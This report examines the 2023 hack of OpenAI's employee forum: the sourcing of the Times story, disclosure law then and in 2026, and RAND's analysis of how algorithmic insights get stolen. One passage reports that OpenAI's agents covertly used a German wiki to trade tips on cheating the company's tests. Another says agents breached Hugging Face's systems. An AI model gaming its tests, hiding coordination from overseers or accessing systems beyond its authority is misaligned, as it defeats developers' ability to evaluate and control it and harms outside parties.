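# The 2023 hack of OpenAI's internal messaging systems

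## What did the hacker take, and how do we know?

In early 2023 a hacker got into the internal messaging systems of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and took details about the design of its AI technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work. Executives told the staff and the board of directors but not the public or the police, and the breach stayed private until The New York Times reported it on 4 July 2024. Most of what has been published about the breach still relies on that article.

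### What there was to steal

Few people outside the technology industry had heard of OpenAI until it released ChatGPT in late 2022. In March 2023 it released GPT-4 but chose not to publish the model's architecture or the details of its training. The breach came at about the time when OpenAI's know-how had become very valuable and the company was sharing less of it. Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that staff had raised security concerns internally before ChatGPT came out (*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, carried by AsiaOne, 2026).

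A company like this holds several kinds of information, and a thief can do very different things with each.

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it behaves. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model on suitable hardware without repeating the training.

Source code is the text of the programs that engineers write to prepare data, train a model and serve it to users. A thief with the code could see in detail how the company did each of these things, but without the weights would still have to gather the data and pay for the training to get a working model.

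Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design knowledge used to build better models, such as how to arrange the parts of a network or which promising idea failed when tried at scale. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, calls them "algorithmic secrets". In an interview quoted in Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, he named them alongside model weights as things foreign actors might steal. An insight can be short enough to fit in a chat message.

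Customer data covers what users type into ChatGPT and what the company knows about them. Stealing it harms users but does little to help a rival build a better model.

Of the four, algorithmic insights are the most likely to appear in a staff discussion forum. Reuters' sources said that OpenAI used to keep much of its research documentation on GitHub, a service for storing code, and Slack, a workplace messaging program. OpenAI and one of those sources told the agency that the company has since restricted access to sensitive work, as AsiaOne reported. The sources did not say whether OpenAI was still keeping research documentation on these services in early 2023, and the Times did not name the software the hacker entered, so we can't conclude that the employee forum ran on Slack. But the sources' account makes it plausible that OpenAI's internal messages contained research material as well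 as office talk.

### The Times report, claim by claim

The Times reporter Cade Metz first reported the hack in *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets, Raising Fears That China Could, Too* (2024). Other newspapers reprinted the article, and one of the fuller copies is the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024).

Metz reported that a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems and stole details about the design of its technology. Two people familiar with the incident said the hacker took the details from an online forum where employees discussed OpenAI's latest technologies. Both spoke anonymously because the information was sensitive. Metz gave no example of a stolen detail. The word "secrets" in the headline is stronger than anything in the body of the article, which has only "details about the design" of the technology. That description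 puts the material under algorithmic insights, but it could cover anything from a passing remark about a new feature to a working recipe for training a model.

According to the same passage, the hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI "houses and builds its AI". The natural reading is that the hacker did not reach the model weights, although Metz did not use that term. The Times also stated under its headline that the breach did not reveal the code behind OpenAI's systems.

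These negative claims are harder to support than the positive ones. An investigator can show that an intruder read a forum from a single trace, but needs good records of everywhere else to show that the intruder went no further. Metz did not say whether the two sources had worked on the investigation or had heard its results from executives along with the rest of the staff. OpenAI also did not bring in the FBI or any other law enforcement agency, which might have formed its own view. SecurityWeek's *Hacker Stole Secrets From OpenAI* (2024) called the breach "relatively insignificant" and added that one must assume it was no worse than the firm told its employees. That assumption may well be right, but there is not enough published evidence to check it.

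The two sources told Metz that executives revealed the incident at an all-hands meeting in the company's San Francisco offices in April 2023. The executives also informed the board. The sources' account of the meeting is more reliable than their account of what the hacker did, because the whole company heard the announcement and many people could have contradicted a false account.

Metz also reported, citing the two sources, that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. He wrote that executives thought the hacker was acting alone and knew of nothing connecting the person to another country's government, but he did not describe the evidence behind this belief. The executives kept quiet about the hack for these two reasons.

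The Times had its own interest in the subject because it had sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft for copyright infringement over the use of Times news content in AI systems. Metz disclosed the lawsuit in the article. A reader might reasonably take it into account when judging the article's tone or the prominence of China in its headline. The lawsuit gives little reason to doubt that the breach took place, because OpenAI acknowledged it.

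### What OpenAI confirmed

Two OpenAI employees spoke to the Times under their own names. Metz quoted Matt Knight, the head of security, on hiring foreign talent and on the company's investment in security, but not on the breach. Liz Bourgeois, a spokesperson, rejected Aschenbrenner's account of OpenAI's security, "notably this incident, which we addressed and shared with our board". Bourgeois said that the breach, the company's response and the disclosure to the board all came before Aschenbrenner joined.

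That clause is the only direct confirmation of the breach in the article. It is missing from the copy in the Malaysian newspaper The Star, *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*, which cuts Bourgeois' statement short before the reference to the incident and also omits the line about informing the board. That version contains two anonymous sources and no acknowledgement from OpenAI. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* wrongly reported that OpenAI had not confirmed the breach.

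OpenAI repeated the acknowledgement to other outlets within days. A spokesperson said the company had "identified and fixed the underlying security issue" and had told its board and employees in 2023, according to FOX Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach*. *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024) quoted an almost identical sentence that OpenAI emailed to the trade site TechRepublic.

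Business Insider's *OpenAI's latest reputation problem* (2024) gives the most specific statement about what the hacker did not touch. It reported that OpenAI had described the hacker as a private individual without government affiliation and had said that the breach affected no source code repositories, where a company stores its programs. SecurityWeek also reported that OpenAI said source code was not accessed, but quoted no such statement.

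Business Insider quoted only a few words about the fix and paraphrased the rest, so we don't have OpenAI's exact wording on the repositories. The article also wrongly calls Aschenbrenner a former board member and says OpenAI never mentioned the hack to anyone, although executives had announced it to the whole staff. The repository claim agrees with the Times report and is probably accurate, but it covers only code taken from the repositories themselves. Engineers often paste pieces of code into messages when they ask each other for help, and a hacker reading a forum could see them without opening a repository. We don't know whether that happened here.

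OpenAI has acknowledged on the record that a security flaw led to an incident, that it fixed the flaw, and that it informed staff and the board in 2023. None of its statements to the Times, FOX Business, TechRepublic or Business Insider describes what the hacker took. The claim that the hacker stole design details comes from Metz's two anonymous sources. OpenAI had several chances to deny it and there is no record that it did, which is some evidence that the claim is true.

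Much of the other coverage in July 2024 adds no independent support. Reuters' *OpenAI's internal AI details stolen in 2023 breach, NYT reports* (2024) and GZERO Media's *Oh BTW, OpenAI got hacked and didn’t tell us* both relayed Metz's findings and attributed them to the Times. Some outlets also changed or added details. Metz described a single hacker, but Business Insider and TechRepublic wrote "hackers". ITPro added that the breach was not believed to have exposed any training data, algorithms or results, a list that appears in neither of the two reprints. If "algorithms" includes design ideas, the list also contradicts the story's main finding.

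### When it happened

Metz placed the intrusion in "early" 2023 and the all-hands meeting in April. Reports often misdate the hack itself to April, as Wodecki (2024) did in *OpenAI Failed to Report 2023 Hack, No Customer Data Taken* and Newser did in *OpenAI Kept Mum After Hacker Stole Its Secrets*. Verdict mistakenly wrote that executives learned of the breach in April. Morris (2024), in *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases*, kept the hack and the meeting separate. The intrusion can't have happened later than the meeting, but the meeting's date doesn't show when the hacker got in or when OpenAI noticed, so nobody outside the company can say whether executives told their staff within days or after a couple of months.

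Aschenbrenner's recollection may not be about the 2023 breach. In a June 2024 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that he had written an internal memo about security while at OpenAI and that a "major security incident" followed a few weeks later, according to Transformer. Metz took this to mean the 2023 breach. But Bourgeois said that OpenAI had dealt with that breach before Aschenbrenner joined. If so, it cannot have followed a memo he wrote as an employee. Either one of them has the order of events wrong, or Aschenbrenner was describing a second incident that OpenAI has not publicly identified. It is unclear from the available accounts which is true, so it is safer not to use his description as evidence about the early 2023 intrusion.

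With those corrections, the sequence runs as follows.

- **Early 2023:** A hacker enters OpenAI's internal messaging systems and takes details from the employee forum.
- **April 2023:** Executives tell employees at an all-hands meeting. They also inform the board, though Metz's wording leaves it unclear whether they did so in the same month.
- **Later in 2023:** Aschenbrenner is working at OpenAI, having joined after the company dealt with the breach, by its own account.
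- **April 2024:** OpenAI dismisses Aschenbrenner.
- **4 June 2024:** Patel publishes the interview in which Aschenbrenner mentions a major security incident.
- **4 July 2024:** The New York Times reports the 2023 breach.
- **By 8 July 2024:** OpenAI has acknowledged the breach to several other outlets.

### What OpenAI and the Times left out

Neither Metz's report nor OpenAI's statements of July 2024 answer the questions an investigator would ask first.

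- **How the hacker got in.** OpenAI referred to an "underlying security issue" and went no further. A stolen password, a deceived employee, a software bug and a badly configured server would all fit the phrase.
- **How long the access lasted.** There is no published date for the entry, the discovery or the repair, and no account of what gave the hacker away.
- **Which discussions the hacker read.** OpenAI was finishing GPT-4 in early 2023, so its staff may well have been discussing that model on the forum, but no source connects the stolen details to it. It is also unclear whether the hacker saw a handful of threads or copied the whole forum.
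- **Who the hacker was.** Executives believed it was a private individual. They have not given a name or a nationality, or said whether they identified a particular person or merely found no sign of a government.
- **What became of the material.** The hacker may have kept it, deleted it, sold it or shown it to others. Metz reported no sale, leak or ransom demand, and also no assurance from OpenAI that it had recovered anything.

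Independent security researchers told the Times that they had recently found bugs that let them view OpenAI employees' internal communications, according to Business Standard's reprint of the story, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The bugs came to light more than three years after the breach and are not evidence of how the earlier hacker got in. But they show that someone without government backing can reach an AI company's private discussions, which makes the executives' belief in a lone hacker more plausible.

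## Why did OpenAI keep the breach private, and did it have to disclose it?

The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives kept the breach private because the hacker had stolen no information about customers or partners, and because they had concluded that national security was not at risk. They believed the hacker was a private individual and knew of no link to a foreign government. On the published facts, OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose the breach in 2023, and the AI laws passed since then would probably not have required disclosure either.

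### Do the reasons hold up?

The first reason concerns what OpenAI owed its customers. People need to know when their data is stolen so that they can change a password or watch a bank account, but OpenAI's customers had no such steps to take because their records were safe. The national security worry was that a foreign government could use OpenAI's designs to build better AI, which it could do whether or not customer records were safe.

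The second reason addresses national security, but it depends on OpenAI's conclusion about who the hacker was, which nobody outside the company can check. If OpenAI never identified the hacker and only found no sign of a government, its evidence was weak, because government hackers often pose as ordinary criminals and some governments hire private hackers. The FBI, unlike OpenAI, could have obtained records from internet providers by court order and compared the intrusion with intelligence on foreign hacking groups.

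The belief about the hacker appears to be why OpenAI did not call the FBI, but the Times article does not explicitly say so. In The Star's copy, the two facts appear in consecutive sentences, and the article gives no separate explanation for not contacting law enforcement.

US officials had reason to want to know about the breach even if the executives were right that the hacker was a private individual. A private individual can sell or publish stolen material, and the flaw that let this one in may also have been open to others until OpenAI fixed it. According to GZERO Media, some employees reasoned that if a private individual could get in, so could China. GZERO added that the US, which was using export controls to keep advanced chips from China, would have to change its approach if China could take what it needed from poorly secured companies.

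### The case for silence

A public account of a break-in can show other attackers where a company is weak, and may encourage them to attack before it has finished its repairs. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates companies that sell shares to the public, adopted rules on reporting hacks in 2023. It had cut back its first draft to address concerns that too much disclosure could increase cybersecurity risk, according to HSF Kramer's *SEC Finalizes New Cybersecurity Disclosure Rules* (2023).

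Companies also seldom announce thefts of trade secrets. Rivals learn from an announcement that the material is in circulation, and the thief may learn that it is worth more than they thought. If the hacker really was a lone individual with no buyer in mind, OpenAI had a sensible reason not to draw attention to the value of the stolen material.

These arguments are weaker against a short notice published after the repair. OpenAI could have said that a hacker had read an internal forum and that it had fixed the flaw, without explaining how the hacker got in. OpenAI told reporters roughly this in July 2024, and there is no sign that the disclosure helped anyone attack the company.

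OpenAI's decision not to tell the FBI is harder to defend than its decision not to tell the public. An FBI investigation takes up staff time, and a prosecution can bring details into open court. But a confidential report would not have alerted other hackers, and executives had already trusted the entire staff with the news.

### What the law required in spring 2023

Every US state has a law that requires companies to notify people when someone steals certain personal information about them. OpenAI is based in San Francisco, so California's law is the obvious one to check. Section 1798.82 of California's Civil Code, as in force from 1 January 2023, defined a breach as the unauthorized acquisition of data that "compromises the security, confidentiality, or integrity of personal information" (California, 2022).

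The statute defines personal information narrowly, as either a person's name combined with something sensitive, such as a social security number, bank details or medical information, or a username or email address together with its password. A discussion of how to train a model fits neither category, even though it may be valuable to a competitor.

This reasoning overlooks OpenAI's own employees. The statute protects any California resident, including a company's staff, but the Times' sources ruled out only the theft of information about customers and partners. Staff sometimes paste passwords into work messages. If the hacker copied an employee's login details, OpenAI may have owed that employee a written "Notice of Data Breach", and an announcement at an all-hands meeting would not have been enough. Nobody has reported that this happened. Even if it did, the public might not have found out,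 because California requires a company to send a sample notice to the state's attorney general only when it has to notify more than 500 residents.

The SEC's rule on disclosing cybersecurity incidents came too late to apply to the breach. The rule, announced on 26 July 2023, requires companies that file reports with the SEC to disclose an incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors (SEC, 2023). The first disclosures were due no earlier than 18 December 2023. Before then, public companies had only SEC guidance from 2011 and 2018 (WilmerHale, *SEC Adopts Cybersecurity Disclosure Rules*, 2023). Even if the SEC had adopted the rule a year earlier, it would not have bound OpenAI, which was a private company.

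So neither law required OpenAI to announce the theft of design details or report it to the police. OpenAI's contracts with its partners may have had stricter terms, but none have been made public in connection with the breach.

The first reported reason for keeping the breach private closely matches the distinction state law makes between personal information and other information. This suggests that executives may have asked whether they had to tell anyone rather than who would benefit from knowing, but no account of their discussions is public.

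### The same facts under the rules of late 2026

Lawmakers have since written reporting rules for companies that build the most capable AI models. If a hacker took similar forum discussions from OpenAI today, but no model weights, the company would not have to report it in California or New York. It probably wouldn't have to in the European Union either, though the European text is more open to interpretation.

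California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025), and the law took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of "frontier models", which it defines as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it.

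The law's full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of critical safety incident. The closest to the 2023 breach is theft of or unauthorized access to model weights "that results in death or bodily injury". The forum theft involved no weights, as far as we know, and injured nobody. Two others cover a model that escapes control and hurts someone, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely.

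The last kind is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which includes more than $1 billion in damage to property, whether tangible or intangible. The damage must come from something a model does, such as helping to build a weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. A person copying messages from a forum therefore does not qualify, however valuable the stolen secrets are.

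A report under SB 53 would also stay out of public view, because AGORA's text exempts these reports from California's public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary for the legislature and the governor, but it must anonymize and combine the incidents and leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is not yet in force. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note from the law firm Wiley. The amended text, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses California's definition of a critical safety incident, including the words "death or bodily injury".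 It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, instead of California's 15 days, and also exempts their reports from public disclosure. Under the act, a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as damage to property, so OpenAI would not have to report a theft merely because it lowered the company's valuation.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most powerful ones, to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The duty began to apply on 2 August 2025, and companies had a further year to comply (The Star, *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply*, 2025). OpenAI has signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to meet the duty (Constantin, *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, 2026).

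The code's safety chapter, included in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, sets a five-day deadline when a company's model is involved in causing "a serious cybersecurity breach", such as a cyberattack or the "exfiltration", or removal, of model weights. The glossary extends exfiltration to "weights or associated assets" taken from secure storage, but does not define associated assets. A lawyer could argue that they include detailed notes on a particular model's design.

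Applying this to the 2023 breach would be a stretch, because a staff forum doesn't easily count as secure storage and no model was involved in the intrusion.

 

The AI Act's own definition of a serious incident also takes precedence over the code. That definition is based on harms such as "serious harm to property or the environment", according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*. If OpenAI had to file a report, it would send it to the AI Office and possibly to national authorities. The code provides for companies to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports, but not of their incident reports.

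The FRONTIER Act, a bill proposed in the US Congress, would go further than the state laws. It would make unauthorized access to model weights reportable even if it harmed nobody, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. But that requirement, too, covers only the weights, not the knowledge of how to produce them.

The SEC's disclosure rule is the one most likely to make a similar theft public. It isn't specific to AI or to particular types of data. Gary Gensler, then the agency's chair, said that losing files in a hack, like losing a factory in a fire, could matter to investors. AsiaOne reported in November 2026 that OpenAI was planning an initial public offering. Once its shares trade publicly, OpenAI will have to disclose any material theft of design secrets in a public filing. The company can delay the filing if the US attorney general finds that immediate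 disclosure would seriously endanger national security or public safety. But OpenAI would first decide for itself whether a theft was material, and executives who considered it as minor as they did the 2023 breach might decide that it was not.

### How OpenAI handled other incidents

If the first reported reason reflects a general policy, OpenAI would disclose incidents that expose customers' data and keep others private. It did disclose the two clearest cases of such exposure.

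In March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. It also exposed payment details, including the last four digits of card numbers, for a small share of paying subscribers. OpenAI took the service offline and published a technical explanation within days. At about the same time, it told only its staff and board about the hacker. But users had already noticed the bug, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it secret.

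In November 2025 OpenAI announced that an attacker had stolen data from Mixpanel, a company it used to analyze traffic on its website for developers. The data included names, email addresses and approximate locations. California's definition of personal information does not cover a name and an email address without a password, so OpenAI may have disclosed more than that state's law required. Privacy law elsewhere is broader.

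The evidence fits the second half of the prediction less well. In October 2024 OpenAI disclosed that a suspected China-based group had posed as a ChatGPT user and emailed malicious software to its staff, according to Fiegerman (2024), in *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees*. OpenAI's defenses stopped the attack, which exposed no customer data, so the company had little to lose by describing it. The disclosure came three months after the Times had revealed that OpenAI had kept quiet about a successful attack. OpenAI also disclosed in October 2026 that it had found a hidden recorder in a conference room, and federal agents arrested one of its engineers in the case.

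The closest parallel to the 2023 breach is an intrusion in June 2026. Deutscher (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude* that three researchers from the security startup Hacktron AI got into OpenAI's private code on GitHub. Sources told The Wall Street Journal that the code contained OpenAI's "algorithmic secrets". The researchers alerted OpenAI on 24 June, and it released a fix within 14 hours. The Journal's report and Hacktron's own account did not appear until September, and Deutscher mentions no earlier announcement by OpenAI. This silence is easier to excuse than the one in 2023 because the intruders were researchers who reported the problem themselves.

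The German wiki incident is harder to excuse. For about two months in 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, used a largely dormant programming wiki to swap tips on cheating in the company's tests. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that independent researchers counted more than 15,000 edits by AI agents. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

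OpenAI confirmed the "wiki incident" on 5 September, after Reuters reported it, and acknowledged that such cases needed more transparency, according to The Star's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). It also promised a framework for disclosing cases in which its models behave in unintended ways, though this might not cover a human hacker reading a staff forum.

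According to Nolan, the European Commission said it had received a report about the wiki from OpenAI but would not say when. A company can therefore meet a reporting duty while the public still relies on journalists to learn what happened.

OpenAI does seem to disclose incidents that expose customers' data, but it doesn't reliably stay silent about other incidents. Another explanation is that OpenAI discloses what outsiders are likely to discover anyway. That fits the ChatGPT bug and OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that its agents had breached the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. It doesn't fit the wiki case, because OpenAI said nothing even though the agents worked on a public website, many of them under names that referred to the company. Neither explanation is secure, because there are so few cases and the comparison leaves out any incident that never became public.

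## How much could stolen design details help a foreign state?

OpenAI's executives did not consider the breach a threat to national security, but some employees feared that China could steal the same kind of material. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, sent members of the board a memo arguing that the company was not doing enough to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets.

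Whether he was right to worry depends partly on how much a state could gain from design details alone. If AI methods had improved at their usual pace, a state that stole everything OpenAI learned in a year would have gained at most about as much as it would from tripling its computing power. The employee forum is unlikely to have contained all of that knowledge.

### The memo and the dismissal

Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which looked for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. He told Patel in June 2024 that he had found the company's security "egregiously insufficient" to protect model weights or algorithmic insights from foreign actors. He said he first showed the memo to a few colleagues and a couple of leaders, who mostly called it helpful. After a "major security incident" a few weeks later, he sent it to a couple of board members. Within days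 he learned that leadership was very unhappy, and he received an official HR warning. By his account, the HR representative told him it was racist to worry about Chinese Communist Party espionage.

OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that he was one of two researchers dismissed for alleged leaking. Aschenbrenner says the alleged leak was a brainstorming document on safety and security that he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback. He says that when he asked what was confidential in it, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do anything a human mind can) by 2027 or 2028.

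He also says OpenAI named the memo as a major reason for firing him. When Patel pressed him, he said more narrowly that his earlier warning over the memo was why the company fired him over the document instead of warning him again.

OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told the Times that the company appreciated his concerns and that "this did not lead to his separation", according to The Star. Her statement appeared a month after the interview. Transformer had asked OpenAI for comment in June and received no response. More than a week after the interview, the blogger Zvi warned readers in *OpenAI #8* that they had heard only one side.

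The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Bourgeois denied that the concerns led to Aschenbrenner's departure, but she did not say in her published statement whether OpenAI warned him for taking them to the board. A company can object to an employee bypassing managers without objecting to what the employee said. The detail in Aschenbrenner's account and his admission that he was not always diplomatic make it somewhat more credible. But nobody has published the memo or the HR warning, so outsiders can't settle the matter.

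### Was the memo about this breach?

The Times dated the memo to after the 2023 breach and took that breach to be the incident Aschenbrenner described. If the breach was that incident, he must have been working at OpenAI and have already written the memo by early 2023.

His start date makes this unlikely. Patel says he joined when the superalignment team had just started, and OpenAI announced that team in July 2023. Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into ...*, also says he joined the newly launched team in 2023, some months after his previous employer collapsed in November 2022.

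Aschenbrenner also said that OpenAI fired him right before his "cliff", the date when an employee first gains the right to company shares. The cliff usually comes after one year. If his did, he started in about spring 2023, around the time executives told staff about the breach or shortly afterward, so he could hardly have written a memo at OpenAI several weeks before the hacker got in.

This fits Bourgeois' statement that OpenAI had dealt with the breach before he arrived, and it makes a second, unidentified incident the more likely explanation. A footnote to Patel's transcript says that an earlier link there pointed to the wrong incident, but does not identify the right one. The memo is therefore better evidence of how one employee saw OpenAI's security later in 2023 than of how the company reacted to the hack.

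### Why protect ideas before models?

Aschenbrenner made his wider argument in *Situational Awareness*, an essay series he published in June 2024. Goldman reports that he launched an investment fund at the same time, based on the same forecasts. This gave him a financial interest in persuading people that AGI was near.

Aschenbrenner argued that stolen weights are only as useful as the model they belong to. He thought GPT-4's weights would not help China much without the method behind them, while the weights of a future AGI would matter enormously. But AI companies were already developing the methods they would need to build it, including ways to keep improving models once they ran short of text from the internet. A state that stole those methods in 2024 could still be using them years later. He concluded that companies needed to protect algorithmic insights from states years before they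 needed the same protection for weights.

He estimated that the stolen insights could be worth 10 to 100 times more computing power. He assumed that better methods improve efficiency by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly 3.2 times. At that rate, two years of progress gives a tenfold gain and four years gives a hundredfold gain. He expected American companies to be years ahead of China if they could keep their secrets. He also guessed that US export controls on chips raised Chinese companies' computing costs about threefold, which one year of leaked progress would cancel out.

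The estimate was a forecast about secrets companies would discover between 2024 and the arrival of AGI. Aschenbrenner wrote that the field had published everything until a couple of years earlier, and that the gap between companies would widen later. By his reasoning, a hacker reading OpenAI's forum in early 2023 would have found much less that was both valuable and secret.

### Why ideas are harder to guard

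*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a report from the US research organization RAND, lists 44 routes an attacker could use to obtain this kind of knowledge. The RAND team consulted 20 experts through a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, ten in person and ten remotely. The experts rated how feasible each route was for attackers of different strengths, and the team followed up with interviews and a review of published cases.

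Most of the participants specialized in security, and only one was an AI researcher, so the study is a better guide to how secrets leak than to how valuable they are. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues did not try to estimate the harm from any particular theft.

Thirty-eight of the routes come from RAND's 2024 report on protecting model weights. The other six apply specifically to insights and include reading a screen over someone's shoulder and drawing secrets out of an employee in apparently innocent conversation. A researcher might explain an important training trick in a few sentences at a conference, but could not pass on a large file of weights that way.

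A company can keep its weights on a small number of servers and concentrate its defenses there, but it can't do the same with insights because researchers need them for their daily work. Copies build up in code, shared documents, chat logs and people's memories. Even the most valuable insights can be easy to steal. The transformer, the network design behind modern language models, is simple enough that an eavesdropper could learn it from a phone call.

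The main defense Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose is to give each researcher access only to the knowledge their job requires. An intruder who takes over one account then gets only one part of the research. A forum where employees from different teams discuss the latest technology weakens this defense, although it may also help them do better research.

Aschenbrenner thought companies could protect their secrets despite these difficulties. He estimated that only dozens of people at a company needed to know the details of any one breakthrough. He also pointed to trading firms, which keep their advantage even though an employee could give away a valuable strategy in an hour of conversation.

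### If one person got in, could a state?

RAND grades attackers by the people, time and money they can put into one operation. "OC" stands for operational capacity.

| Grade | Typical attacker | Approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | One person with limited professional skill, several days, up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional hacker making a moderate effort | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
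| OC3 | Criminal group or company insider | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; an insider has less money but more access |
| OC4 | Leading state-backed group | 100 specialists, one year, up to $10 million, with state support |
| OC5 | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

The experts judged some routes feasible even for OC1 attackers, including using exposed passwords, exploiting badly configured systems and tricking employees. These attacks require little skill because they succeed mainly through the defender's mistakes.

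If OpenAI's executives were right that the hacker was a private individual, the hacker was probably in OC1 or OC2, or in OC3 if they had inside access. A state-backed group at OC4 has more people and money and can keep trying for longer, so it could have used the same flaw. The employees' inference therefore holds for the messaging systems while the flaw was open. It doesn't show that a state got in, or that one could have reached the model weights, which the hacker reportedly didn't reach.

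The breach is also weaker evidence about states than the employees' reaction suggests. RAND matches each grade of attacker with a level of protection that would probably stop it. To stop most OC4 operations, a company would need measures such as disconnecting its most sensitive research networks from the internet, shielding rooms against radio signals and restricting employees' foreign travel. OpenAI, whose internal messages were open to a lone hacker, was far below that standard. A capable state could probably have read those messages even if the hacker had not, and the breach suggests that it would not have needed its best people to do so.

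### What is a stolen lead worth?

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research showing that the computing power a language model needs to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. One can use that rate to set a rough upper limit on the value of stolen insights.

If a thief obtains everything a company has learned in the past *m* months, knew none of it before and can use all of it at once, the thief gains as much as if their computing power were multiplied by 2^(*m*/8). For a six-month lead, that is 2^0.75, or about 1.7. The table compares this with the rate Aschenbrenner assumed.

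| Lead stolen | Gain if compute needs halve every eight months | Gain at Aschenbrenner's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7 times | 1.8 times |
| 1 year | 2.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 2 years | 8 times | 10 times |
| 4 years | 64 times | 100 times |

The two rates are close, so Aschenbrenner's large figures come mostly from the long lead he expected. At the rate RAND cites, a tenfold gain requires a lead of about 27 months and a hundredfold gain about 53 months.

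These figures are an upper bound for the 2023 breach, because nobody outside the company knows what the forum revealed. Some of it may already have been public or known to China's AI companies. If the discussions contained nothing a rival could use, the multiplier was one, meaning no gain.

The upper limit is also based on an average rate of progress. A single breakthrough could be worth more than several months of ordinary research, and a measure of how much compute models need to reach a fixed level of performance may not capture methods that give models new abilities.

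Even a 2.8-fold gain would matter to a company short of chips. But the computing power used to train leading models has been growing about fivefold a year, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. At that pace, a leading company would get the same gain from about eight months of hardware growth.

Stolen insights have one advantage over stolen weights, which give the thief a single ready-to-run model. A stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterward. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Anyone who had stolen the core techniques before researchers published them could have made each new generation of their own language models more useful.

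### What a thief would still need

A more efficient method only multiplies the computing power a thief already has. The thief also needs data, and engineers who can make the method work on different hardware. A lone hacker is unlikely to have these, though Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that they could sell the insight to someone who does.

China is better placed to use stolen insights. According to The Star, the Times reported in 2024 that China by some measures produced almost half of the world's top AI researchers, and that its companies' systems were nearly as powerful as the leading American ones. Having so many researchers makes a theft more useful to China, but companies that are only slightly behind have less to learn from it.

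The Chinese company DeepSeek shows how much good methods can achieve with limited hardware. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say its models competed with leading American ones on several tests despite using about a tenth of the computing power and budget, partly because of better algorithms. DeepSeek said the computing for one model's final training run cost $5.6 million. But that figure excluded earlier research and experiments, and analysts have estimated that the company spent well over $500 million on hardware in total.

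Many insights also lose their value quickly because rivals rediscover them or their owners publish them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that some give an advantage for only weeks and others for years. They give reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, as an example of an idea that outsiders can easily notice and reproduce. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. Four months later, DeepSeek published a competing model and described how it was trained.

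Aschenbrenner predicted in June 2024 that American companies would leak key AGI breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. The rapid spread of reasoning models resembles what such a leak might have produced, but it can be explained without theft.

### The 2024 debate about the danger

Some people in the industry doubted that a theft would do much harm. Daniela Amodei, the president of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, told the Times in 2024 that the theft of her company's latest technology would probably not be hugely harmful to society. She thought it might help a bad actor later on, but called that speculative. The Star reported that studies by OpenAI, Anthropic and others had recently found AI not significantly more dangerous than search engines. Meta was giving its designs away because it believed that the risks were slight and that openness would help researchers find and fix problems.

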